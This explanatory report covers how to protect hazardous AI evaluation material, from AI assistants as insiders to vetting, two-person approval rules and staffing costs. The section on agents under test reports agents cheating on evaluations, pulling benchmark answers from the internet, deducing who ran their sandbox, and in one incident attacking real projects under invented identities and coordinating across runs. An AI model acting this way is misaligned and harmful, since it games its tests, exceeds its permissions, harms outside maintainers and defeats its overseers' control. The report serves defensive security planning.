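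The agent with the key was trying to cross a boundary between teams, the kind that a compartment is supposed to enforce. Nothing suggests that the other team's work was dangerous. But if a safeguards engineer told an assistant to find out why a filter failed, the assistant might search just as persistently for the virology transcript, and the engineer might not notice how it got the answer.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, but the two differ in a way that matters for compartments. Forty employees make separate mistakes, while forty copies of one assistant have the same weaknesses, so a document that tricks one copy into revealing a file will probably trick the others. If the ten compartments and three leads share an assistant with a 5% chance per year of exposing everything it can read, the chance of losing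 the whole set rises from 1.5% to 6.4%, and most of that risk comes from the assistant.

A company could reduce this risk by running a separate assistant inside each compartment, with no shared memory, and letting it open only the files that its user may open. That would make the assistant worse at some of the tasks companies buy it for, such as discovering that another team has already solved a problem. The loss seems small for a handful of scoring guides, and a team could keep those away from every assistant except the model that marks the answers.

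Assistants can also help with defence. AISI's engineers used leading models in 2026 to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform.

### Agents under test and the institute's new rules

Test material could also leak through the model being tested. The model has to receive the questions, may be able to run programs, and may benefit from seeing the answers. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. That month, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had exploited flaws in their testing environment and retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the episode and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring program graded them.

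An agent can also learn about the team running it from inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment in which the team runs a model. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this might also be able to work out which AI companies the institute's code names refer to.

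A more serious failure followed in July, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test took action against real people and organisations without instructions to do so, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. To see what the models could do, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

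AISI ran the agents separately, but one of them left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The separation between runs failed because all the agents could reach the same public website. A compartment for test items could fail the same way if agents in two supposedly separate tests could write to a shared folder.

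AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, and staff shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. The institute acknowledged that it had only general-purpose monitoring and no system for watching an evaluation as it ran. It also said it had been too slow to reconsider its internet access policy as models improved.

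AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it fixed these problems. On 1 October it announced that it was resuming most evaluations after the first phase of the work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, reviewed how it designs tests and their environments, and introduced monitoring during tests, which is meant to flag or block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in this kind of test.

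These changes control what a tested agent can reach, not which employees can read a scoring guide. They would still help contain hazardous test items, because an agent with the questions and an open connection could post them anywhere. AISI said in August that it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so its chemical and biological tests should have been less exposed than its hacking tests.

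Cutting off the internet has little effect on a test made up of plain virology questions, since the model only has to answer them. It matters more when the team wants to know what an agent could do for a real attacker, who could search the whole web. Sealing off such a test keeps its material in, but the team may then underestimate the model. Under AISI's new rule, whoever has to approve the connection decides whether to seal off the test.

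## Whether vetting finds dangerous insiders

Access lists and network controls do not stop a person who is allowed to read a scoring guide and plans to sell it. Governments use clearance vetting to keep such people off the list. They are very rare, though, and most positive results from a test for something very rare are false alarms.

### Ten dangerous people in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 people apply for work with hazardous test items and 10 of them are dangerous. If a screen catches 80% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 8 dangerous people and 999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are dangerous, and 2 dangerous applicants get through.

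The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did a similar calculation for lie detectors. It assumed 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. An examiner can set a strict pass mark to catch most spies, or a lenient one to flag fewer loyal employees.

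| Screen of 10,000 people, 10 of them dangerous | Dangerous people caught | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 999 | 2 |
| Polygraph, strict pass mark | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Polygraph, lenient pass mark | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The council thought an accuracy of 0.90 was more than a real polygraph could achieve. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and it judged that screening employees would be harder. It also warned that the same limits apply to any screening method of similar accuracy. There seems to be no comparable figure for a full clearance investigation, and one would be difficult to produce because nobody knows how many spies have passed.

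Whether someone who fails a polygraph is likely to be a spy depends more on how rare spies are than on how accurate the test is. The National Research Council calculated that if 10,000 criminal suspects took the test, half of them guilty, at least 83% of those who failed would be guilty. If 10,000 employees took the same test, 10 of them spies, at least 95% of those who failed would be innocent. Nobody knows what share of applicants for AI testing jobs are dangerous, but it may be well below 1 in 1,000.

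Doctors who screen for a rare disease usually follow the first test with a more accurate one. The polygraph has no such follow-up, but investigators can spend more time on the people they have doubts about. If a second check were as accurate as the first one in the example and its errors were independent, it would cut the 1,007 flagged applicants to about 106, of whom about 6 would be dangerous. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods this way but found no serious studies of it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a practised liar may fool both sets of investigators.

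These numbers are a strong argument against treating a flag as evidence of guilt, but a weaker one against screening a small team. Suppose a biology evaluation team needs 20 people and draws them from the same 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 20 is dangerous is about 2% without a screen and about 0.4% with the first screen in the table. To fill the 20 posts, the team would screen about 22 people and turn away two, both almost certainly harmless. Losing them matters little if many others could do the job, but a lot if they are among the few virologists who can write the questions.

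The benefit also depends on the screen being as good as the example assumes. With the lenient polygraph, the chance that the team includes a dangerous person falls only from 2.0% to 1.6%. The council thought several American agencies appeared to use fairly lenient pass marks. It worried that officials who trusted such a test too much might relax their other precautions, which could easily cancel out a gain this small.

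### What vetting can establish

The council distinguished questions about a specific event, such as whether someone took a file home yesterday, from general ones, such as whether they have ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. A specific question has a clear answer that an investigator may be able to check. People may not know how to answer a general question truthfully, because they and the examiner may disagree about what counts.

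Much of a clearance investigation covers facts that can be checked, such as whether an applicant's name and doctorate are real, whether they owe money they didn't declare, and whether a brother works for a foreign ministry. Vetting should therefore be better at finding false identities, hidden debts and undeclared ties than bad intentions. Hidden debts are also far more common than spies, so a check for them produces fewer false alarms for each real case it finds. Investigators still have to judge what a hidden debt means, and most people who conceal one probably do so out of embarrassment.

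Government vetting can also allow prosecutors to charge applicants who lie. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in China, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to join the CIA. He concealed the payments on his forms and in interviews. These false answers gave prosecutors grounds to charge him in 2010, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. A private employer that discovered the same lies could only have refused to hire him. Public accounts do not make clear how much the vetting helped to expose him.

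Some people may never apply because they expect investigators to find them out. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value as a deterrent and as a way of drawing out admissions. It based this on field reports and indirect evidence, and noted that the effect depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The same may be true of vetting in general. Deterrence is almost impossible to measure, because someone who decides not to apply leaves no record, and harmless people who dislike intrusive questions stay away too.

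Agencies can limit false alarms by testing fewer people. In 2006 and 2007, the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. An evaluation team could likewise require clearances only for people who can read its most dangerous items.

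Even perfect vetting at hiring could not detect a decision that the applicant has not yet made. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, an article mostly about AI systems as insiders, report that most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined, rather than arriving with hostile plans. Infiltrators may be less common among known cases partly because vetting stops some of them before they join. The most skilful may also remain undiscovered.

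If most insiders turn after the first investigation, continued vetting may be more useful than that investigation. People with clearances must report a new foreign partner or a large debt, and managers have regular occasions to ask about such changes. This duty works best for honest people in trouble, who can get help before anyone exploits them. A committed spy will not report, and Martin and Mercer write that security specialists still struggle to find reliable signs that a person is becoming a risk.

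### People who handle dangerous pathogens

The closest existing parallel to vetting an evaluation team is the American system for vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens. Like evaluators, many of them are civilian scientists at universities and companies whose ordinary work gives them knowledge that an attacker would want. Laboratories have the advantage that they can lock up and inventory their vials, whereas an evaluation team can't do this with an answer that one of its virologists remembers.

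Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the FBI assesses everyone who asks for access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as able to do the most harm. Applicants send in a form and fingerprints, and FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person". The law defines restricted persons by category, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

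This is a much lighter check than Developed Vetting. The steps the FBI lists don't include an interview or conversations with referees, and by the end of 2004 the bureau was routinely finishing within 45 days. In 2024 the government refused access to 18 people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). That figure doesn't show how many of them would have misused a pathogen, because a person with an old conviction is restricted whether or not they have any interest in weapons.

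The system grew out of the anthrax attacks of 2001, when somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Many people dispute the conclusion, including some of his former colleagues. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

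If the FBI was right about Ivins, his case gives some support to deeper checks than the FBI's database search. A panel of mostly psychiatrists and other clinicians who studied his medical records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have kept him from holding a clearance. Investigators who had looked at those records might have excluded him. But most people with a psychiatric history are harmless, so a rule that excluded them would produce a great many false alarms, and it might discourage scientists from getting treatment.

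Ivins's apparent motive would have made him even harder for vetting to catch. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of security failures for managers of nuclear sites, think the best available evidence points to Ivins. They believe he mainly wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax, which he had spent his career studying, and did not intend to kill many people. Investigators looking for disloyalty or foreign ties would have found neither. An evaluator might do something similar on a smaller scale, such as leaking a transcript to prove that a model is dangerous. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the case is not evidence about vetting. Either way, it cannot show whether the FBI's database check works, because the anthrax letters were sent before the check existed.

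After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to make sure that people with access to select agents were reliable. The board had to weigh security against continued progress in the life sciences. Its final report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), advised strengthening existing measures but not creating a formal national reliability programme like the one the armed forces use for people who handle nuclear weapons. The board found little evidence that such programmes could identify a future insider. It preferred to have laboratories build a culture in which staff feel responsible for security, and it wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or sort it by risk. In a follow-up, the board recommended careful hiring and strong leadership,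 and asked institutions to assess the unintended consequences of any new measure, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*.

Another expert committee reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening, and it spent half of its chapter on personnel on how laboratories monitor and manage staff after screening. The committee thought screening was incomplete without help from the people who work in the laboratory every day. Approvals lasted five years at the time, and the committee pointed out that a great deal can change in a person's life in that period.

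In 2012 the government put the select agents most open to misuse in a top tier and required each laboratory that holds them to run its own suitability programme. The laboratory has to assess people before they get access, keep assessing them afterwards, and train staff to report problems with themselves or their colleagues. The government also cut the maximum length of an FBI approval to three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, people whose duties never bring them into contact with a pathogen need neither FBI approval nor a suitability assessment, as long as an approved person escorts them.

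An evaluation team could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Everyone with access to hazardous test items would undergo a records check, the employer would run a suitability programme for people who read the most dangerous ones, and a technician repairing the server would have an escort. The records check would be the hard part for a private company, because the FBI's authority to run these checks covers people who work with pathogens and toxins, not people who write questions about them. The absence of an attack under the American rules does not show whether they prevented one, because attacks by laboratory workers were already extremely rare before the rules.

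### Spies who held clearances

Researchers have studied convicted spies for decades, partly hoping to find traits that investigators could look for. The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has compiled a database from public sources. A 2017 study based on it covered 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Many of them, including the most damaging, held clearances.

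Some spies passed polygraph tests as well as background checks, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Ana Montes is a rare proven example of an infiltrator who got through vetting, because she agreed to work for Cuban intelligence before she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

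Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph test. Bunn and Sagan write that he also searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. They conclude that organisations should most closely watch the people who know how the security system works. In an evaluation team, these would include whoever administers the access lists and reads the logs.

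Cases like these show that vetting sometimes fails, but not how often. Suppose 100 people try to join an agency in order to spy on it. Whether vetting stops 90 of them or none, every spy later caught inside the agency will have passed vetting. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would need to know how many of the people whom vetting kept out would have spied. No such count exists, and rejected applicants never get the access that would show whether they would have spied.

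Studies of spies also lack a proper comparison with loyal staff. If half of all convicted spies had money problems, that would mean little without knowing how many of their honest colleagues did too. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research at PERSEREC and elsewhere, acknowledges that understanding of some insider threats has improved but significant gaps remain.

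### Warnings that nobody passed on

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from intelligence agencies, armies, bodyguards, banks and other organisations, partly through a 2011 workshop. They warn managers against assuming that background checks will solve the problem of insider threats. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. Some insiders act under duress. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland forced two bank managers to help with a robbery by taking their families hostage, which no background check could have prevented.

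In other cases, colleagues noticed warning signs and did nothing. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had spent years telling colleagues and superiors that he approved of suicide bombers, yet his formal evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have been slow and unpleasant, the army needed psychiatrists, and officers at his old post knew he would soon move to another. Each post kept its own detailed files on his conduct, and the army destroyed them when he moved. Two FBI-led task forces had information about his emails to an extremist preacher, and each thought the other was following them up.

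Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had talked to fellow workers about a coming holy war. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did.

These failures are a problem for organisations that rely on both vetting and compartments. Bunn and Sagan observe that restrictions on sharing information help explain why people ignore even obvious warnings. If a member of a virology team starts copying files late at night and arguing with colleagues about money, only the three others on the same access list may see it. The security office may not know what the team does or what would be unusual for it. A team could reduce this problem by giving one security officer enough access to understand its normal work, though this would add one more reader of the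 material.

Warning signs are much easier to recognise afterwards. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure describes only the saboteurs, so it doesn't show how well such worries would work as a screen. If one in ten harmless employees also worries a colleague in any given year, a company with 10,000 staff will get about 1,000 reports for every handful of real saboteurs. A report of this kind is a good reason to talk to the employee, but it is weak grounds for dismissal.

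Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something went wrong, so their guide cannot show how often background checks or staff reports succeed. It is most useful as a list of ways a seemingly sound system can fail.

### Watching staff and supporting them

An employer can try to catch insiders by monitoring access logs, alerts and recorded sessions. This has a clear advantage over vetting because it starts from a specific event. Suppose software flags 100 people who copied restricted scoring guides without an obvious reason, and 10 of them are dangerous. An interview that catches 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 10% of the others would pick out 17 people, 8 of them dangerous. If every applicant had the same interview, fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it picked out would be dangerous. An evaluation team that can afford only a few thorough investigations would do better to save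 some of them for people flagged for their behaviour.

Constant monitoring may also create some of the dangerous insiders it is meant to find. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) argue that relying too heavily on restrictions and surveillance can alienate staff and make the problem worse. They investigated whether staff who feel valued and fairly treated by their employer are less likely to cause harm.

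First they examined three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately did damage. They scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, relations with colleagues, and how supportive the insider thought the employer was. The support score was negative in all three cases, and the engagement score was negative in two. The score for relations with colleagues was negative in only one, so two of the insiders got on fairly well with their colleagues while betraying the organisation.

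Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who run insider-threat programmes. They asked one person from each organisation how supportive and fair their colleagues found the employer, and how often staff committed computer theft or sabotage. Twenty-three organisations gave usable answers. Organisations that scored one point higher for support, on a five-point scale, scored about one point lower for misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The link with fairness was weaker (slope −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.12).

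The evidence is thin, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited through a single information-sharing group and its contacts, so the organisations don't represent employers in general. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The same person judged both the mood of the staff and the amount of misbehaviour, so someone who liked the employer might have rated both favourably. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an organisation may treat everyone more harshly after several thefts. Moore and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

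The researchers also built a computer simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 staff. It produced about six insider incidents in 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied 50% more slowly and satisfied again 50% faster, it produced half as many. The simulation adds little to the survey, because the researchers assumed that incidents come from disgruntled employees.

Even weak evidence may justify measures that are cheap and worth having anyway. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and dealing with managers who bully. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* presents supportive management as a complement to rules and monitoring, which seems right. Good management will not stop an infiltrator like Montes or a person whose family is in danger, so a team still needs its logs for such cases. It might help with the larger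 group who become threats after they join.

Evaluators have some unusual reasons to become disgruntled. They may be unable to publish their best work or explain it to a future employer, and they may lose an argument about whether a result is alarming enough to delay a release. An evaluator who thinks managers have buried a dangerous finding will often have the transcript that proves it, and may leak it. Giving staff an independent person to whom they could show such a transcript would make a leak less likely, and would also help address the problem of abuses hidden inside compartments.

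## Whether a second person prevents misuse

An evaluator who passes vetting and later decides to leak a scoring guide can act alone unless copying the guide requires two people. American nuclear forces adopted a two-person rule during the Cold War, partly out of fear that one unstable or disloyal person might damage or set off a bomb.

### Two people beside a weapon

The two-person rule is meant to ensure that nobody can carry out a wrong or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon alone, according to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Missile silo equipment also enforces the rule, because a launch takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

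Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, both people must be trained for the task and certified by a programme that screens people who work with the weapons. Each must understand the work well enough to notice a wrong step promptly, and must act at once to stop it. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires both to be in a position to detect a wrong step. Someone without these qualifications can enter a no-lone zone only when escorted by a qualified pair.

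The US Air Force counts it as a violation if a person alone in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they did nothing. It also bars two people with only interim certificates from working as a team, and the guard who controls the entrance from pairing with someone inside. A Department of Defense directive keeps people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without permission, off any two-person team that could reach a weapon. An evaluation team could apply the same reasoning by barring administrators who can edit approval records from approving exports.

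### Opening, exporting and reading

A hazardous test item is usually a file, and a team could require a second person when somebody opens it, when somebody sends it out of secure storage, or the whole time somebody is reading it.

| Form of the rule | What the second person can see | What it can stop | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval to open | Who is asking, for which file and why | Curious colleagues, a thief with one stolen login | Misuse by someone with a good reason to open the file |
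| Approval to export | The file itself and where it is going | Copying a whole test set to an outside address | Photographs of the screen, anything the reader remembers |
| Two people present | The reader's behaviour | Photographs and handwritten copies | Anything the reader remembers |

Requiring a second person to approve exports comes closest to the nuclear two-person rule. An export happens at a definite moment, the approver can inspect exactly what is about to leave, and a refusal stops it. But the approver must be able to recognise an answer key in a harmless-looking spreadsheet, so for a virology test the approver should probably be a member of the virology compartment.

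Requiring a second person's approval to open a file is a weaker safeguard, because the approver sees only the request. If a colleague with a marking job due on Friday asks for the scoring guide on Wednesday, an honest approver will say yes whatever the colleague plans to do with it. The rule is still useful against people with no plausible reason to ask. It also leaves a record of who opened what, which would help an investigator after a leak.

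Having one person watch another read works badly for protecting information, because the watcher cannot see somebody memorise an answer. Two technicians leave a weapon behind when they finish working on it, but a virologist who has read a scoring guide still remembers part of it after leaving the room. The watcher also has to understand the material to notice anything odd, so the team ends up with an extra person who knows the answers.

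Supervised reading limits how much a reader can take away. Few people could memorise 200 detailed scoring guides in an afternoon, so supervised reading may suit an outside expert who visits once to check a sample. It does little to protect a threat model, because the important part may fit in a paragraph.

Running a model with its safeguards off is more like weapons work. Each session can produce new hazardous text. A second evaluator can read the prompts as they are entered and end the session if the prompts depart from the plan. The second evaluator will also see the output, but on a small team that person may already have access to it.

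### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two-person rule the company introduced for the release of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic wanted to make it less likely that an attacker who had compromised one employee's account could reach the weights.

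OpenAI said in a 2024 post about the security of its research systems that access to storage holding model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a time.

Both descriptions concern model weights. Anthropic's description covers test items only if they are among the "other priorities" that it says its wider security programme protects. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, but this measure relies on the weights being a very large file. A set of scoring guides is tiny and could pass through such a limit unnoticed, so an export approval would matter more for test items than for weights.

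Anthropic also does not claim that its measures stop a determined insider with the right job. The security standard it was meeting covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and therefore excludes anyone who can use the two-party system. That system may well stop some of them, but Anthropic presents it mainly as protection against stolen accounts. RAND's security levels go further and would require two people for the most sensitive material, as part of a defence against foreign intelligence services.

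### What the second approval is worth

Suppose that 0.5% of staff would misuse their access, which is an invented figure. With no second approval, one employee in 200 is willing and able to steal a file. If every request needs one approver, and only another corrupt person would approve a theft, the chance that both the requester and the approver are corrupt is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000.

This estimate is far too optimistic, because a corrupt employee can lie to an honest approver or put pressure on them. If that works on one approver in ten, the chance that a given employee is corrupt and gets past the approver is 0.005 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. The rule still cuts successful thefts by 90%. For a team of 40 people, the chance that at least one of them could take a file falls from 18% to 2%.

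Most of the benefit of requiring a second person depends on how the team chooses approvers. If a thief can ask ten colleagues in turn, and each independently has a one in ten chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| How approvers behave | Chance that a theft gets approved | Employees who could succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approver needed | 100% | 1 in 200 |
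| Approver clicks yes to nearly everything | 90% | 1 in 222 |
| Thief can ask ten colleagues in turn | 65% | About 1 in 310 |
| One approver, whom the thief cannot choose | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Only a corrupt approver would agree | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |

Software can prevent much of this by picking the approver and sending every refusal to the security office. A would-be thief would then have one attempt, and the security office would learn of it if the approver refused.

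None of these figures accounts for what people memorize. The export rule cannot stop a corrupt employee who wants only an answer or two and can remember them. If half of the corrupt employees are in this group, about one employee in 360 could still succeed, even with well-chosen approvers. The rule is much better at preventing the loss of a whole test set than the loss of its most dangerous answer.

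### When both partners fail together

Multiplying the two partners' probabilities of failure is valid only if they fail independently. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. He was writing about the size of guard forces, but a second approver is also an extra person relied on to catch a bad act.

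Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may not improve security. A "common-mode" error defeats all the supposedly separate protections at once, and every extra guard is another potential insider. "Social shirking" means people check less carefully when they think others are checking too. "Overcompensation" means people take greater risks because they feel protected.

Bunn and Sagan describe two cases in which both members of a pair failed. In a Northern Irish bank robbery, the vault would open only if two managers cooperated, so the thieves coerced both and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. In the other case, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984. Both were Sikhs, and a few months earlier she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. One guard was a longstanding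 favourite, and the other had recently joined the unit.

The bodyguards shared a grievance, and so might an evaluator who wants to leak a suppressed result and the colleague who has to approve the export. An outsider like the bank robbers would have to find out who the approver is, which is hard if the software chooses from 50 people when the request comes in but easy if the compartment has only four members. An approver from outside the compartment would be more independent but would know less about the material being exported.

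Shirking may be the more common problem. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. An approver who gets 30 requests a day from friends, and has never seen a harmful one, will probably stop reading the reasons. The requester may also take less care, assuming the approver will catch any mistake. Norman shares Steve Kelly's worry that staff will get round inconvenient controls, which an evaluation team might do by agreeing to approve each other's requests without reading them.

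Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown why guard numbers need careful thought, but not that extra guards are a bad idea. He pointed out that a small force may have too few people to run a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Adding guards can therefore raise the chance that one of them is an insider, while also making an insider easier to contain.

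Part of the disagreement is about how much each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so that it shrinks but never reaches zero.

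The same numbers can apply to approvers if any one of them can block a request. Under Sagan's assumption, one approver stops 75% of bad requests, two stop 84% and three stop 83%. Under Bunn's, the figures are 75%, 87% and 90%. A second approver helps under both assumptions, but a third helps only under Bunn's, and only slightly. An evaluation team that already requires one approval therefore has some reason to consider requiring two for its most dangerous exports, but little reason to require more.

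These are illustrations, and Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong the effects were. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force that kept growing while the organisation's ability to supervise it stayed the same. Infiltrators eventually made security worse as the force grew, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The result follows largely from the assumption that supervision stays fixed, so it is best read as a warning against adding approvers without checking how they approve. At a Stanford talk transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his theoretical exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

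### The argument in high-containment laboratories

Biologists argued over the two-person rule after the FBI blamed an army scientist for the anthrax letters. People who wanted tighter security often proposed that nobody should be alone with dangerous pathogens. A National Research Council committee examined the idea in 2009 and found that participants were using "two-person rule" to mean quite different rules.

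The strictest two-person rule, borrowed from nuclear weapons work, has one person work while another only watches. More commonly, laboratories require only that nobody works alone, so the second person does a separate task nearby. At a Harvard centre the committee visited, the second person helps with difficult procedures. Some laboratories station the second person outside, in contact by camera or regular voice calls. Most of these laboratories had adopted the rules for safety, so that somebody could call for help after an accident.

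The directors of the main American laboratories at the highest containment level opposed a mandatory two-person rule and preferred video monitoring. They said the rule would often force people to enter or stay in a dangerous space just to satisfy it, especially at night and at weekends, and that an idle observer could cause mistakes by adding stress, distraction and time pressure. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought neither video nor the two-person rule was effective as laboratories then practised them, but that video was worth improving.

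The committee thought even a careful observer might miss a theft, because a thief needs only a trace of a microbe to grow a large culture. Counting vials would not reveal the theft either, because the number would stay the same. The committee recommended that laboratories control and record who has access to pathogens, and that they use a "no one works alone" rule as a safety measure where a risk assessment showed a need.

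A thief can copy a test item and leave the original in place, as with a pathogen. The directors' safety objection mostly doesn't apply, because a second person at a screen is in no physical danger. An evaluation team can also track its material more closely than a laboratory can, because software can record every time somebody opens, copies or sends a file, while a camera can't see a microbe on a glove. For exports, the second person can therefore check an exact record instead of trying to interpret a colleague's movements.

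The committee noted that watching live video in laboratories is expensive and takes staff who can recognise illicit activity, and that some laboratories kept recordings for only a few weeks. An evaluation team could have a qualified colleague review a random sample of sessions afterwards, including ones that an approver had passed. It would need to keep the records for years, because the theft of an answer might not be discovered until long afterwards.

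## What the controls cost in staff and collaboration

The second person on a task uses time that the team would otherwise spend on testing. If each of ten evaluators spends one day a week running models with the safeguards off, putting a second evaluator in every session would take another ten working days a week, or two full-time jobs. Export approvals take much less time, since six a day at ten minutes each add up to an hour. Clearance vetting leaves posts empty while investigators work, and some good candidates can't apply.

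### How long a clearance takes

The British government does not publish an average time for Developed Vetting (DV). In November 2025 an MP asked what share of DV cases had finished within 95 days in each of the previous six months. The minister replied that the vetting agency was meeting its targets but gave no figures (Cabinet Office, *Government Departments*, 2025). The following April he declined to disclose the longest wait of the past two years, saying that such detail could prejudice national security (Cabinet Office, *Defence*, 2026).

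UK Security Vetting aims to complete 85% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days, according to *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which handles clearances for the civil nuclear industry. ONR's own decision then took another 38 days on average. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the agency finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, and that nearly a third of cases in 2022–23 took more than 180 days. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), ministers say a recovery programme that ended in April 2024 solved the problem. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says DV can take over six months.

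The US Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers "high-risk" vetting cases, which include Top Secret clearances. The fastest 90% took an average of 148 days from start to finish in January to March 2026, down from 220 days in July to September 2025. The target is 75 days.

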